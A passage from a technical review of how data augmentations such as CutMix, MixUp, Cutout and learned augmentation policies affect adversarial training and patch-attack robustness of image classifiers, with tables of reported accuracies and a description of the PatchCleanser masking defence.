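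| final, 55.18% | best, 52.67% | PGD-100 | 2.5 points |
| final, 48.71% | final, 42.46% | AutoAttack | 6.3 points |
| best, 49.15% | best, 48.21% | AutoAttack | 0.9 points |
| final, 48.71% | best, 48.21% | AutoAttack | 0.5 points |

The PGD rows come from Tack and colleagues and the AutoAttack rows from Li and Spratling. The two groups' baselines differ by up to two points under AutoAttack, so small differences between the two sets of rows are not meaningful. In the table, the choice of checkpoint matters even more than the choice of attack. AutoAugment prevents most of the late decline, as Tack and colleagues found, but it hardly improves on a network with early stopping.

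On the small network, AutoAugment raised accuracy under PGD above the baseline late in training, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed below the baseline. The checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy scored 42.62% under AutoAttack, lower than the final checkpoint's 43.28%. Relying on a weak attack can therefore lead researchers to choose a worse checkpoint and overestimate its robustness.

CutMix has the same problem to a greater degree. *AROID* tested WRN-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with 50-step PGD, restarted ten times, and with AutoAttack:

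| Augmentation | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop and flips | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Cutout | 55.3% | 52.9% |
| CutMix | 60.1% | 53.4% |
| AutoAugment | 58.8% | 54.6% |
| IDBH | 58.2% | 55.3% |

CutMix ranks first under PGD but third under AutoAttack, where its gain over the baseline shrinks from 4.6 points to 1.1. *AROID* attributes this drop to gradient masking. Rebuffi and colleagues found that measured robustness was only slightly inflated in their CutMix networks, but they used TRADES and weight averaging, and plain PGD training with soft labels may behave differently. Cutout keeps the ordinary label, and its small gain appears only under AutoAttack.

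Part of the original contradiction may arise because different studies used the name AutoAugment for different recipes. The full recipe includes flips, crops and a Cutout square. Li and Spratling suspect that the earlier studies used its colour and shape edits without some or all of the rest. They also point to differences in training and network size.

Another negative result fits both suspicions. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, combined AutoAugment with pad-and-crop and flips but describe no Cutout step. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 50.00% to 48.11% on an 18-layer network and from 55.58% to 53.99% on WRN-34-10. They measured it with the GAMA attack, which gives scores within about half a point of AutoAttack's. In *AROID*, by contrast, the full recipe gained 2.3 points on WRN-34-10. Addepalli and colleagues'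 training already included weight averaging and another technique against overfitting, and their baseline was about three points higher than the one in *AROID*. When little overfitting remains, heavy augmentation has less of it to reduce but still makes the images harder to fit.

### Pairing plain images with heavily edited ones

Addepalli and colleagues start from a bound in the theory of transfer between datasets. A network trains on augmented images, the source *s*, and has to perform on ordinary test images, the target *t*:

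$$\epsilon_t(f) \;\le\; \epsilon_s(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(s,t) + \lambda$$

The error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus half the distance between the two kinds of image, plus the lowest combined error that any single network of this type can reach on both. More varied images lower the first term by reducing overfitting, heavier edits raise the second, and a larger network lowers the third. This agrees with Li and Spratling's account, though their reasoning is different. Neither group can calculate the best strength from its theory.

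Their remedy, DAJAT, trains on plain and heavily edited versions of every photograph together:

1. Make one plain version with pad-and-crop and flips, and one to three versions with AutoAugment.
2. Attack each version separately, with two large steps instead of ten small ones. The perturbation limit grows during training, which keeps such a short attack stable.
3. Average the TRADES losses of all versions, and add a penalty when the network's predictions for the unperturbed versions differ.
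4. Keep two sets of batch normalisation settings, which rescale the network's internal values, one for plain images and one for edited images. Use only the plain set at test time.

On the 18-layer network with two AutoAugment versions per image, DAJAT reached 85.99% clean accuracy and 51.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A strong TRADES baseline with weight averaging, trained for 200 epochs instead of 110, reached 81.99% and 51.45%. DAJAT therefore gained four points of clean accuracy at this size and almost no robust accuracy. On WRN-34-10, it gained 3.5 points of clean accuracy and 0.8 points of robust accuracy.

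Addepalli and colleagues also replaced AutoAugment with other operations. The table gives the 18-layer network's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under GAMA, first with each operation alone and then with the operation paired with one plain version.

| Operation | Alone: clean, robust | Paired with a plain image: clean, robust |
|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop and flips | 82.41%, 50.00% | 83.69%, 51.30% |
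| Cutout | 82.38%, 50.14% | 84.91%, 51.40% |
| MixUp | 79.08%, 45.07% | 85.18%, 50.18% |
| CutMix | 79.03%, 41.57% | 82.33%, 50.90% |
| CutMix, improved recipe | 82.01%, 47.65% | 84.58%, 50.97% |
| AutoAugment | 82.54%, 48.11% | 84.94%, 51.23% |

MixUp and CutMix give very poor results unless they are paired, so pairing makes the choice of operation much less risky. But two plain versions of the same photograph already reach 51.30%, and nothing in the right-hand column improves on that by more than 0.1 points. In this table, the extra variety improves clean accuracy but leaves robust accuracy about the same. Elsewhere in the paper, what seems to be the same plain pair scores 49.88%, and AutoAugment would improve on that by 1.4 points. Because of this discrepancy, it is unclear whether the heavy edits themselves add any robustness.

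This recipe needs the separate normalisation settings. With one shared set and three AutoAugment versions, robust accuracy dropped from 51.81% to 43.57%, and without the penalty on differing predictions it fell to 4.20%. Varied edits don't always need separate settings, since Li and Spratling trained without them using IDBH, which also varies its edits.

### Choosing the edits for each image

IDBH applies the same random recipe to every image from the first epoch to the last. *AROID* instead trains a second network, the policy, which looks at each image and outputs the probabilities of the possible edits. The edits come in the same four groups as in IDBH. For an image *x* and its edited version *x̂*, the policy tries to maximise

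$$\big[L(\hat{x} + \delta) - L(\hat{x})\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\big[L_0(\hat{x}) - L_0(x)\big]$$

*L* is the loss of the classifier being trained, δ is an adversarial perturbation, and *L*₀ is the loss of a fixed classifier from standard training without augmentation. The first bracket is large when an attack on the edited image does a lot of damage. The second is large when the edit makes the image hard to recognise even without an attack. λ controls the hardness, and a larger value gives gentler edits. Another penalty preserves diversity by keeping the probability of every edit from becoming very high or very low.

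The program cannot calculate a gradient through an edit such as a crop, so it tries eight random sequences of edits on each image and raises the probability of those that score above average. It updates the policy once every five training steps.

On CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, the learned policy mainly saves time:

| Method | Clean | Robust, AutoAttack | Search time in GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
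| AutoAugment | 83.27% | 49.20% | 5,000 (older GPU) |
| IDBH | 84.23% | 50.47% | 413 |
| Learned policy | 84.68% | 50.57% | 9.5 |

The learned policy is as robust as IDBH, and its search is more than 40 times faster, because IDBH trains a complete network for each of its 80 combinations, taking about five hours each on average. On WRN-34-10 the learned policy led IDBH by 0.62 points of robust accuracy (55.91% to 55.29%), but IDBH used settings tuned for the 18-layer network. The lead is also smaller than the 1.16-point difference between two results for the pad-and-crop baseline on WRN-34-10, which scored 52.26% in *AROID* and 53.42% in Li and Spratling's earlier paper, even though the training recipes look the same.

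The ablations test the hardness account more directly than the headline scores do. Choosing edits uniformly at random from the policy's full menu gave 81.00% clean and 49.18% robust accuracy on the 18-layer network. That is one point more robust than pad-and-crop and 1.5 points worse on clean images, as expected of images that are varied but too hard. The learned policy beat random choice by 3.7 points on clean accuracy and 1.4 on robust accuracy. Removing the second bracket, which limits the distortion, lowered robust accuracy by 1.2 points, and removing the first lowered it by 0.6. Without the diversity penalty, robust accuracy fell to 22%, but this is weak evidence about the value of variety, because the policy had put all its probability on a few edits and could no longer explore.

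On the one image that *AROID* followed through training, the learned policy rarely chose Random Erasing, especially with large rectangles, before epoch 100, when the learning rate first drops and robust overfitting usually sets in. This suggests turning on Random Erasing only after that drop, but a single image is slim evidence, and *AROID* does not test such a schedule. Across ten images from a single checkpoint, the probability of erasing differed widely, even between three images of frogs, while the probabilities of CropShift and flips hardly varied.

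### Hard images and hard edits

A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues may seem to contradict the advice to raise hardness. They removed the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images after 100 epochs of adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

They also trained networks on only the hardest 10,000 images. Standard training worked almost as well on these as on the easiest 10,000 (77.60% clean accuracy against 78.46%). Adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of only 8.68% on the hardest images, which is worse than guessing, compared with 39.56% on the easiest. In another test, a network trained without the hardest 5,000 images resisted attacks on almost none of them, while one trained with them included resisted attacks on nearly all of them. Both tests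 support their explanation that robust overfitting comes from memorising hard images.

Lee and colleagues measure the difficulty of photographs, whereas Li and Spratling use hardness to describe edits. A hard photograph comes back unchanged or nearly unchanged in every epoch, so the network can memorise its label, while a random edit is different each time. Li and Spratling's fixed-position experiment links the two findings, because Cutout helped less when it always hid the same square. Lee and colleagues' results do support the idea of an upper limit on hardness. Removing hard images helped up to about 20% of the training set and then began to hurt, and the best share to remove depended on the perturbation limit.

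If both accounts are right, a good augmentation should be weaker on images that are already hard. The policy in *AROID* could learn to do this, but the paper does not compare the policy's choices with the difficulty of the images. Instead of removing hard images, Lee and colleagues softened their labels slightly. This raised robust accuracy by a similar amount and lowered clean accuracy by less.

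## How model size, architecture and extra data change the result

When Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 alone, CutMix beat pad-and-crop at every size, from an 18-layer residual network to one with 267 million parameters. On photographs of house numbers, CutMix had almost no advantage. It did worse than pad-and-crop when a mid-sized network also trained on 500,000 extra images. On ImageNet, adding CutMix together with MixUp and Random Erasing has raised robust accuracy in some studies and lowered it sharply in others. Model capacity accounts for much of this variation, because a small network may not have enough capacity to fit images that are both edited and attacked.

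### Small and large networks on CIFAR-10

Rebuffi and colleagues used weight averaging for all six networks and tested them at 8/255 with their combination of three strong attacks.

| Network | Clean: pad-and-crop → CutMix | Robust: pad-and-crop → CutMix | Robust gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% → 80.57% | 50.52% → 52.28% | 1.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% → 83.35% | 52.52% → 54.80% | 2.3 |
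| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% → 86.09% | 54.44% → 57.50% | 3.1 |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.89% → 86.18% | 55.13% → 58.09% | 3.0 |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.80% → 87.80% | 55.69% → 59.25% | 3.6 |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% → 87.25% | 57.17% → 60.07% | 2.9 |

The gain is about two points on the ordinary residual networks and about three on the wide ones. The differences among the wide networks are small enough to be due to chance. WRN-28-10 with CutMix slightly outperforms WRN-70-16 with pad-and-crop, even though WRN-70-16 has seven times as many parameters and takes far longer to train.

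Clean accuracy depends more on model size. CutMix lowers it by 2.6 points on ResNet-18 and 1.3 points on ResNet-34, but raises it by between one and two points on every wide network. Li and Spratling's 18-layer network lost no clean accuracy with CutMix, perhaps because they used mostly smaller patches. Small patches are therefore the safer starting point for a network of that size.

CutMix also raised robust accuracy against L2 attacks with a limit of 128/255, from 72.56% to 76.12% on WRN-28-10 and from 74.50% to 76.66% on WRN-70-16.

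### CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and SVHN

Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other datasets at 8/255. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset and network | Clean: baseline → CutMix | Robust: baseline → CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.05% → 62.97% | 28.75% → 30.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 59.65% → 65.76% | 30.62% → 33.24% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 53.27% → 53.69% | 21.83% → 23.83% |
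| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 92.87% → 94.52% | 56.83% → 57.32% |

CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a large network has little to learn from. Moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 adds 0.6 points of clean accuracy without CutMix and 2.8 points with it.

On SVHN the robust gain is only half a point, which could be chance. Rebuffi and colleagues expected a small gain because SVHN images often contain several digits. The label names only the digit in the centre, not its neighbours in the house number. If CutMix pastes a 16 by 16 patch from a picture of an 8 over the middle of a picture of a 3, the patch may hide the 3 completely, yet the new label is still 75% "three". If the patch lands in a corner instead, the label becomes 25% "eight" because of content the network ought to ignore.

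Operations that keep the label avoid the second problem. Li and Spratling's IDBH recipe gained seven points on SVHN, but its baseline was nine points weaker than this one.

### Adding real images

Rebuffi and colleagues also tested CutMix together with the 500,000 extra web images that had removed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

| Network and attack | Robust: baseline → CutMix | Change (points) |
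|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 63.05% → 62.06% | −1.0 |
| WRN-70-16, L-infinity 8/255 | 65.88% → 66.56% | +0.7 |
| WRN-28-10, L2 128/255 | 80.08% → 80.96% | +0.9 |
| WRN-70-16, L2 128/255 | 81.04% → 82.23% | +1.2 |

The extra pictures alone raised WRN-28-10's accuracy under the L-infinity attack from 54.44% to 63.05%, almost three times the gain from CutMix without them. They also removed robust overfitting, and preventing that was the main reason to use CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy when CutMix was added on the smaller network to its limited capacity. They say new photographs are more useful than edited copies of old ones, and WRN-28-10 is too small to make use of both.

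CutMix helped the same network under the L2 attack, which seems to contradict the capacity explanation. However, the L2 limit may be easier to train for. The L2 networks reach about 94% clean accuracy, compared with 89% to 90% for the L-infinity networks, so they may have more spare capacity. All four changes in robust accuracy are about a point or less, so they support the explanation only loosely. Clean accuracy rose with CutMix in all four cases, by 0.5 to 1.7 points.

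### Transformers and ImageNet

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and exchanges information between all patches from the first layer on. Convolutional networks start with small filters that cover only neighbouring pixels. In standard training, transformers need heavy augmentation to do well, usually a bundle of MixUp, CutMix, Random Erasing and RandAugment. Researchers disagree on whether this bundle also suits adversarial training. The ImageNet tests below use the usual perturbation limit of 4/255.

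**The case against the bundle.** Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, first trained a very small transformer, XCiT-N12, on 100 of the ImageNet classes. They tried all sixteen combinations of the four operations on top of crops, flips and colour changes. The attack was the cross-entropy stage of AutoAttack. These are the seven best combinations and the full bundle:

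| Added to the light edits | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random Erasing | 67.28% | 39.22% |
| nothing | 66.78% | 39.22% |
| MixUp | 61.04% | 38.56% |
| MixUp and Random Erasing | 60.46% | 38.26% |
| MixUp and CutMix | 62.04% | 38.18% |
| RandAugment | 65.34% | 37.64% |
| RandAugment and Random Erasing | 64.76% | 37.62% |
| all four | 56.64% | 35.38% |

CutMix alone is not among the best seven, so it scored at most 37.62%, below MixUp. On CIFAR-10, CutMix scored higher than MixUp. Attacks that use plain cross-entropy tend to make networks trained on soft labels look more robust than they are, so MixUp and CutMix may be further behind than the table shows.

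On the full ImageNet dataset, researchers trained a larger transformer, XCiT-S12, with 26 million parameters, and changed the training recipe one step at a time. With the full bundle, the model reached 28.70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Raising the perturbation limit gradually over the first ten epochs added 0.7 points, and removing the four heavy operations added 9.4. A tenfold increase in weight decay, a penalty on large weights, added another 3.0, bringing the total to 41.78%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Adding Random Erasing back to the final recipe lowered robust accuracy to 40.60%, although it had made no difference in the smaller test.

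The same change of recipe had the opposite effect in standard training, where XCiT-S12 reached 80.53% clean accuracy with the heavy recipe and 78.96% with the light one. In adversarial training, two other transformer-like networks also became more robust with the light recipe, by 5.2 and 0.6 points. ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, reached 44.44% robust accuracy with the light recipe, but its training collapsed with the heavy one.

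Debenedetti and colleagues think that heavily edited images use up the network's capacity without improving generalisation enough to make up for this. They also found that the short attacks used during training succeeded more often against the network trained with the light recipe, so it trained on stronger adversarial examples.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) took networks that had already finished standard training on ImageNet and trained them adversarially for 50 epochs with a two-step attack. Some of the networks also have a convolutional stem, a few convolution layers that replace the direct cut of the image into patches. The table shows the effect of adding the heavy augmentation bundle to a baseline with random crops only.

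| Network | Clean: crops → heavy | Robust (AutoAttack): crops → heavy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.4% → 71.0% | 41.6% → 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 69.1% → 69.1% | 42.2% → 47.5% |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 66.8% → 65.2% | 39.1% → 39.2% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 71.2% → 69.9% | 44.3% → 44.0% |

The heavy bundle added about five points on ConvNeXt-T and nothing on the transformer, but the baseline lacks even horizontal flips. With flips and colour changes, the light set that Debenedetti and colleagues recommend, ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem reached 45.3%. The light set therefore accounts for 3.1 of that model's 5.3-point gain, and the heavy bundle for the other 2.2. On the transformer, the light set scored 43.6%, slightly below both the baseline and the heavy bundle.

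The two studies' findings conflict less than their recommendations do. Singh and colleagues also found that ConvNeXt failed to train with heavy augmentation from random weights, and neither study found a gain for transformers. Starting from a trained network seems to remove the harm from heavy augmentation, which then gives ConvNeXt a modest benefit. Extending the training to 300 epochs raised the plain ViT-S to 44.0%, but there was no 300-epoch run with light augmentation, so it is unclear whether heavy augmentation contributed.

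Singh and colleagues tested the operations only as a bundle, so the 2.2 points could come from any of them. They may not all be useful even in standard training. *Configuring Data Augmentations to Reduce Variance Shift in Positional Embedding* (2024) reports that CutMix improved a transformer's clean accuracy on ImageNet, but that adding MixUp to CutMix lowered it again. Debenedetti and colleagues note that the strongest transformers for their size from EasyRobust, a software toolkit for adversarial training, were also trained without heavy augmentation.

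**Transformers on small datasets.** In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) took transformers pre-trained on ImageNet and adversarially trained them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without weight averaging. CutMix and MixUp raised robust accuracy, both separately and together, while RandAugment lowered it. Results were similar for another transformer, Swin-B, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

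They show this only as training curves under PGD-20. They then made CutMix and MixUp the default, so comparing AutoAttack results from before and after that change gives a rough estimate of the effect. On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of the larger transformer ViT-B rose from 48.33% to 49.06%, while its clean accuracy fell from 85.53% to 83.16%. Swin-B gained 1.6 points of robust accuracy. These gains are smaller than those from CutMix on wide residual networks.

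A large network can easily overfit 50,000 images, which is probably why mixing helps more here than on ImageNet, with its 1.28 million. Mo and colleagues conclude that transformers, unlike convolutional networks, benefit from mixing without weight averaging. Li and Spratling's later result for CutMix on an 18-layer network weakens that contrast.

### Imbalanced data

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but many real datasets are long-tailed, with a few very common classes and many rare ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 50 times as many images as the smallest. Its baseline is PGD training with a loss that adds the logarithm of each class's size to the network's output for that class. The network therefore has to produce a higher output for a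 rare class to get it right.

They tuned the strength of each augmentation for an 18-layer residual network:

| Augmentation | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.89% | 35.27% | 31.78% |
| MixUp, α = 0.3 | 65.82% | 38.05% | 32.92% |
| CutMix, α = 0.1 | 64.54% | 37.86% | 32.83% |
| Cutout, 17 by 17 | 65.12% | 36.68% | 33.35% |
| AutoAugment | 71.63% | 37.78% | 33.69% |
| RandAugment | 70.86% | 37.94% | 34.24% |

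MixUp, CutMix and Cutout each raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.0 to 1.6 points and lower clean accuracy by three to four points. Robust accuracy varied by about half a point between repeated runs of the baseline, so the gains are probably real but small. PGD again overstates the gain from mixing. MixUp is 1.4 points ahead of Cutout under PGD but 0.4 points behind under AutoAttack.

Yue and colleagues present the improvement as unexpected, because studies from 2020 and 2021 had found that augmentation alone did not help on balanced data. But Li and Spratling found gains of about the same size on balanced CIFAR-10, 1.0 point for Cutout and 1.5 for CutMix, so the improvement doesn't seem to be specific to long-tailed data.

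Network size mattered here too, with AutoAugment adding 1.9 points on the 18-layer network and 4.4 on WRN-34-10. Results were mixed with other kinds of adversarial training. On both networks, augmentation lowered robust accuracy when the baseline already used adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights and also reduces overfitting. Addepalli and colleagues found the same with AutoAugment on balanced data.

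**A test of the diversity explanation.** Yue and colleagues suspected that variety was the cause. RandAugment normally draws from 14 edits, so they varied the number available:

1. With a single edit, only the contrast change beat the baseline. Three edits that alter brightness or colour (Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize) did much worse.
2. With random sets of 2 to 14 edits, and five repetitions each, robust accuracy rose with the size of the set.
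3. With the three harmful edits removed, the remaining eleven gave 32.12%. Adding back one of the three gave 32.5% to 32.8%, adding two gave 33.0% to 33.5%, and adding all three gave 34.24%.

Edits that do harm alone become useful in a mixture, which is good evidence that variety matters. In the third experiment, the individual steps are about as large as the variation between runs, but the total rise of 2.1 points is larger. Adding edits may also have changed the average hardness, which was not measured.

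The experiment does not include any of the five operations, and one result for CropShift does not fit the simple explanation that more diversity helps. IDBH, Li and Spratling's varied mixture built around CropShift, scored 31.24% on the long-tailed data, slightly below the baseline. Its settings came from balanced data, so better tuning might change this result.

### Generated images and the current leaderboard

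Yue and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on the long-tailed CIFAR-10 images and used it to generate a million new ones, 100,000 for each class. Adding these images raised the 18-layer network's robust accuracy from 31.78% to 39.48%, three times the gain from RandAugment, and its clean accuracy from 68.89% to 72.61%. Part of the gain must come from correcting the class imbalance, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary CIFAR-10. Yue and colleagues did not combine generated images with MixUp, CutMix or Cutout.

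If generated images act like the 500,000 real ones, a large network might gain about a point from adding CutMix, and a smaller one might lose about as much. This is a guess based on one 2021 experiment, and it could be wrong because generated images may contain errors or repeat the training data in ways that real photographs don't.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 survey of RobustBench classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. The best CutMix networks of Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% without extra data and 66.56% with it. The leaderboard cannot show whether CutMix or any of the other four operations still helps at that level, because its entries also differ in network size, training data and training method. Anyone copying a leading entry can check its paper for the augmentation used and for a comparison without it.

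Some recent research borrows the idea of MixUp without using it as an augmentation. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, make two differently augmented copies of the same photograph, attack each copy, and blend the two results. They train the network so that its output for the blend matches the same blend of its outputs for the unperturbed copies:

$$f(\lambda \dot{x}' + (1-\lambda)\ddot{x}') \;\approx\; \lambda f(\dot{x}) + (1-\lambda) f(\ddot{x})$$

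Here *ẋ* and *ẍ* are the two copies, and the primes mark their attacked versions. Both copies show the same object, so the method avoids mixing two classes in one picture. In the reported experiments, it had better clean and robust accuracy than 14 related methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with networks up to WRN-28-10. The method also reduces the attack strength for training images close to a decision boundary, so its results are not evidence for ordinary MixUp.

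## Attacks that replace part of the image

Some attacks completely change a small part of an image and leave the rest alone, as a sticker on a road sign does. Used alone, Cutout, Random Erasing and CutMix mostly don't help more against these attacks than against tiny changes to every pixel, even though they alter training images in a similar way. In the most direct test, a CIFAR-10 network trained on images with randomly placed patches of random pixels had 0.1% accuracy against patches that an attacker had optimised. Cutout is much more useful inside defences that mask the image at test time, where it doubled the share of CIFAR-10 images for which one network's answer is provably safe.

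### The patch threat model

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, let the attacker fill one square region, anywhere in the image, with any pixel values. The attacked image is

$$x' = r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot z$$

where *r* is a grid with 0 inside the region and 1 elsewhere, and *z* holds the attacker's pixels. CutMix uses the same formula, but takes *z* from an ordinary photograph. The limit now applies to the area of the region instead of the change to each pixel. A 5 by 5 patch, a common size for CIFAR-10, covers 2.4% of the image. It changes 75 of the 3,072 values by as much as the attacker likes, whereas an L-infinity attack at 8/255 changes all of them slightly.

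Resistance to L-infinity attacks carries over poorly to attacks that replace part of the image. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested networks adversarially trained on L-infinity attacks against two attacks that someone could carry out with a printer, patterned eyeglass frames on a face and stickers on a stop sign. With frames covering 6.5% of the picture, the best face network kept less than 40% accuracy under the stronger attacks. The best sign network kept less than 50% under the sticker attack. Both kinds of network did resist the L-infinity attacks from their training, so Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the mismatch between the two kinds of attack.

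### Occlusion tests

An occlusion test hides part of each test image and counts how many the network still classifies correctly. In the usual version, which *TdAttenMix* (2025) describes, the program drops patches at random, from the object or from the background. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MergeMix*, ran occlusion tests on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet:

| Share of image hidden | Plain training | MixUp | CutMix |
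|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.46% | 78.74% | 80.16% |
| 50% | 67.94% | 71.85% | 72.92% |
| 80% | 51.65% | 51.45% | 55.95% |
| 90% | 34.08% | 33.08% | 39.69% |

With 50% of the image hidden, CutMix is 5.0 points more accurate than plain training. Most of this advantage comes from its higher accuracy in general, since it is also 4.7 points ahead on whole images. MixUp's lead over plain training disappears once 80% of the image is hidden.

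CutMix helped more on CIFAR-100 with a smaller transformer. Its lead grew from 12.9 points on whole images to 18.8 when half of each image was hidden, while MixUp's shrank from 6.4 to 2.1. This agrees with the blanked-square tests of Yun and colleagues. However, *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found that generic augmentations help with partly hidden vehicles but not enough when much of the vehicle is hidden.

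None of this measures resistance to an attacker, because a blank square only removes evidence, while an optimised patch can also add false evidence. Suppose a network adds up evidence from 16 regions, each contributing one point for the right class. Blanking two regions lowers the total from 16 to 14, which doesn't change the answer. An attacker who controls one region can change the answer by making that region contribute −16, which brings the total to −1. Cutout trains the network to spread its evidence over many regions, but doesn't limit how strongly one region can count towards the wrong class.

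### Random patches against optimised ones

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) tested this difference in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*. They trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 8 by 8 patches, which cover 6.25% of the image. The patches stayed outside the central 10 by 10 pixels so that they would not simply hide the object.

One network trained on randomly placed patches of random values. This is very close to Random Erasing, except that the size is fixed and the centre stays visible. Other networks trained on patches that an attack had optimised against them, with half of each batch left clean. Rao and colleagues reported errors, which convert to these accuracies:

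| Training | Clean | Patch attack, 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random patches | 90.9% | 45.3% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Optimised patches, random position | 90.9% | 83.6% | 81.9% | 42.8% | 36.7% |
| Optimised patches, optimised position | 91.2% | – | – | – | 54.9% |

The three middle attacks put the patch in a random place and start three times. The strongest attack also moves the patch to where it does the most damage, and it combines 33 starts.

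Random patches appear to give a gain of 42 points in a ten-step test, but almost all of it disappears after 100 steps. The gains that Wang and colleagues saw with Random Erasing and CutMix under a pixel attack may also disappear under a longer search, but nobody has reported whether they do.

Training on optimised patches gave models real resistance to patch attacks. It did not reduce accuracy on clean images, whereas ordinary adversarial training does. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images differ enough from clean ones that training on them does not interfere with learning the clean images.

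Random patches did better on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Under the strongest attack, accuracy was 1.2% with plain training, 20.1% with random patches and 89.4% with optimised patches in optimised positions. Training on optimised patches in one fixed position reached only 6.1%, less than random patches, because it gave little protection against patches elsewhere.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain on the same signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They trained networks on images with two blank squares, then attacked the networks with optimised patches covering 2.4% of the image. The training lowered accuracy under attack from 76.1% to 70.0% on a small convolutional network and raised it from 76.6% to 80.7% on a 50-layer residual network. They trained each network only once. The attack used 100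 steps at one random position, so a stronger attack would probably lower all four figures.

These patch experiments did not include CutMix, MixUp or CropShift. CutMix does put misleading content into the image, but its mixed labels train the network to report the class shown in the pasted patch. A defence against patch attacks has to ignore that content.

### Placing the rectangle where it hurts most

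Wu and colleagues built a training method around a simple attack with two steps:

1. Slide a grey rectangle over the image and keep the position that raises the network's loss the most.
2. Fix the rectangle there and run PGD on the pixels inside it, with an almost unlimited range of values.

The first step is Cutout with the hole placed where it harms the classifier most, rather than at random. The second step fills the hole with adversarial content, which Cutout lacks. A faster version tries only the positions where the gradient is largest.

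With 7 by 7 squares on 32 by 32 images, training on this attack gave over 90% accuracy against the stop-sign stickers, or about 85% with the faster search. The trained models also resisted eyeglass frames, which are not rectangular, and patches covering 20% of a face. The stop-sign test had 40 images, so each image changes the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Rao and colleagues note that the patch test used universal patches, each designed to work on any image, which are weaker than patches made for one image.

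Searching for the position takes computation that could go into optimising the content. When Rao and colleagues gave every training method the same budget of 50 forward passes per attack, random positions did better than the full position search on CIFAR-10 (64.3% against 43.5%). On GTSRB, a search that takes less computation by trying one random direction at a time did better than random positions (89.6% against 80.0%). Neither study tested optimised positions with blank content, so the separate effect of optimising the position is unknown. Masking defences provide better evidence on this.

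### Masking the image at test time

Covering the patch would stop the attack, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is. PatchCleanser (Xiang and colleagues) covers many positions in turn and compares the classifier's predictions. It works with any classifier but needs an estimate of the patch's maximum size.

The masks have to be large enough that one of them covers the whole patch wherever it lies. For an image *n* pixels wide, a patch *p* pixels wide and *k* mask positions along each axis, the step between masks and their width are

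$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

For a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image with *k* = 6, the step is 5 and the masks are 9 by 9. That gives 36 masks. The program then works as follows:

1. Classify the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, leave it in place, and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all the answers still agree with that mask's first answer, return it.
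3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority answer.

If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can make the procedure fail. At least one first mask hides the patch and gives the right label, so step 1 can't return a unanimous wrong answer. In step 2, if a first mask leaves the patch visible and gives a wrong answer, at least one second mask will hide the patch and change the label to the correct one, so the wrong answer fails the test. Step 3 can't return a wrong majority, because the first mask that hides the patch would already have passed step 2.

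Certified accuracy is the share of test images on which the classifier passes this check. It can be computed without running an attack, and unlike measured robust accuracy, it is a lower bound on accuracy against every patch of the assumed size. In a comparison by Xiang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a strong patch attack reduced the accuracy of undefended transformers to 0%, while defended transformers kept 93.7% accuracy and had a certified accuracy of 90.2%.

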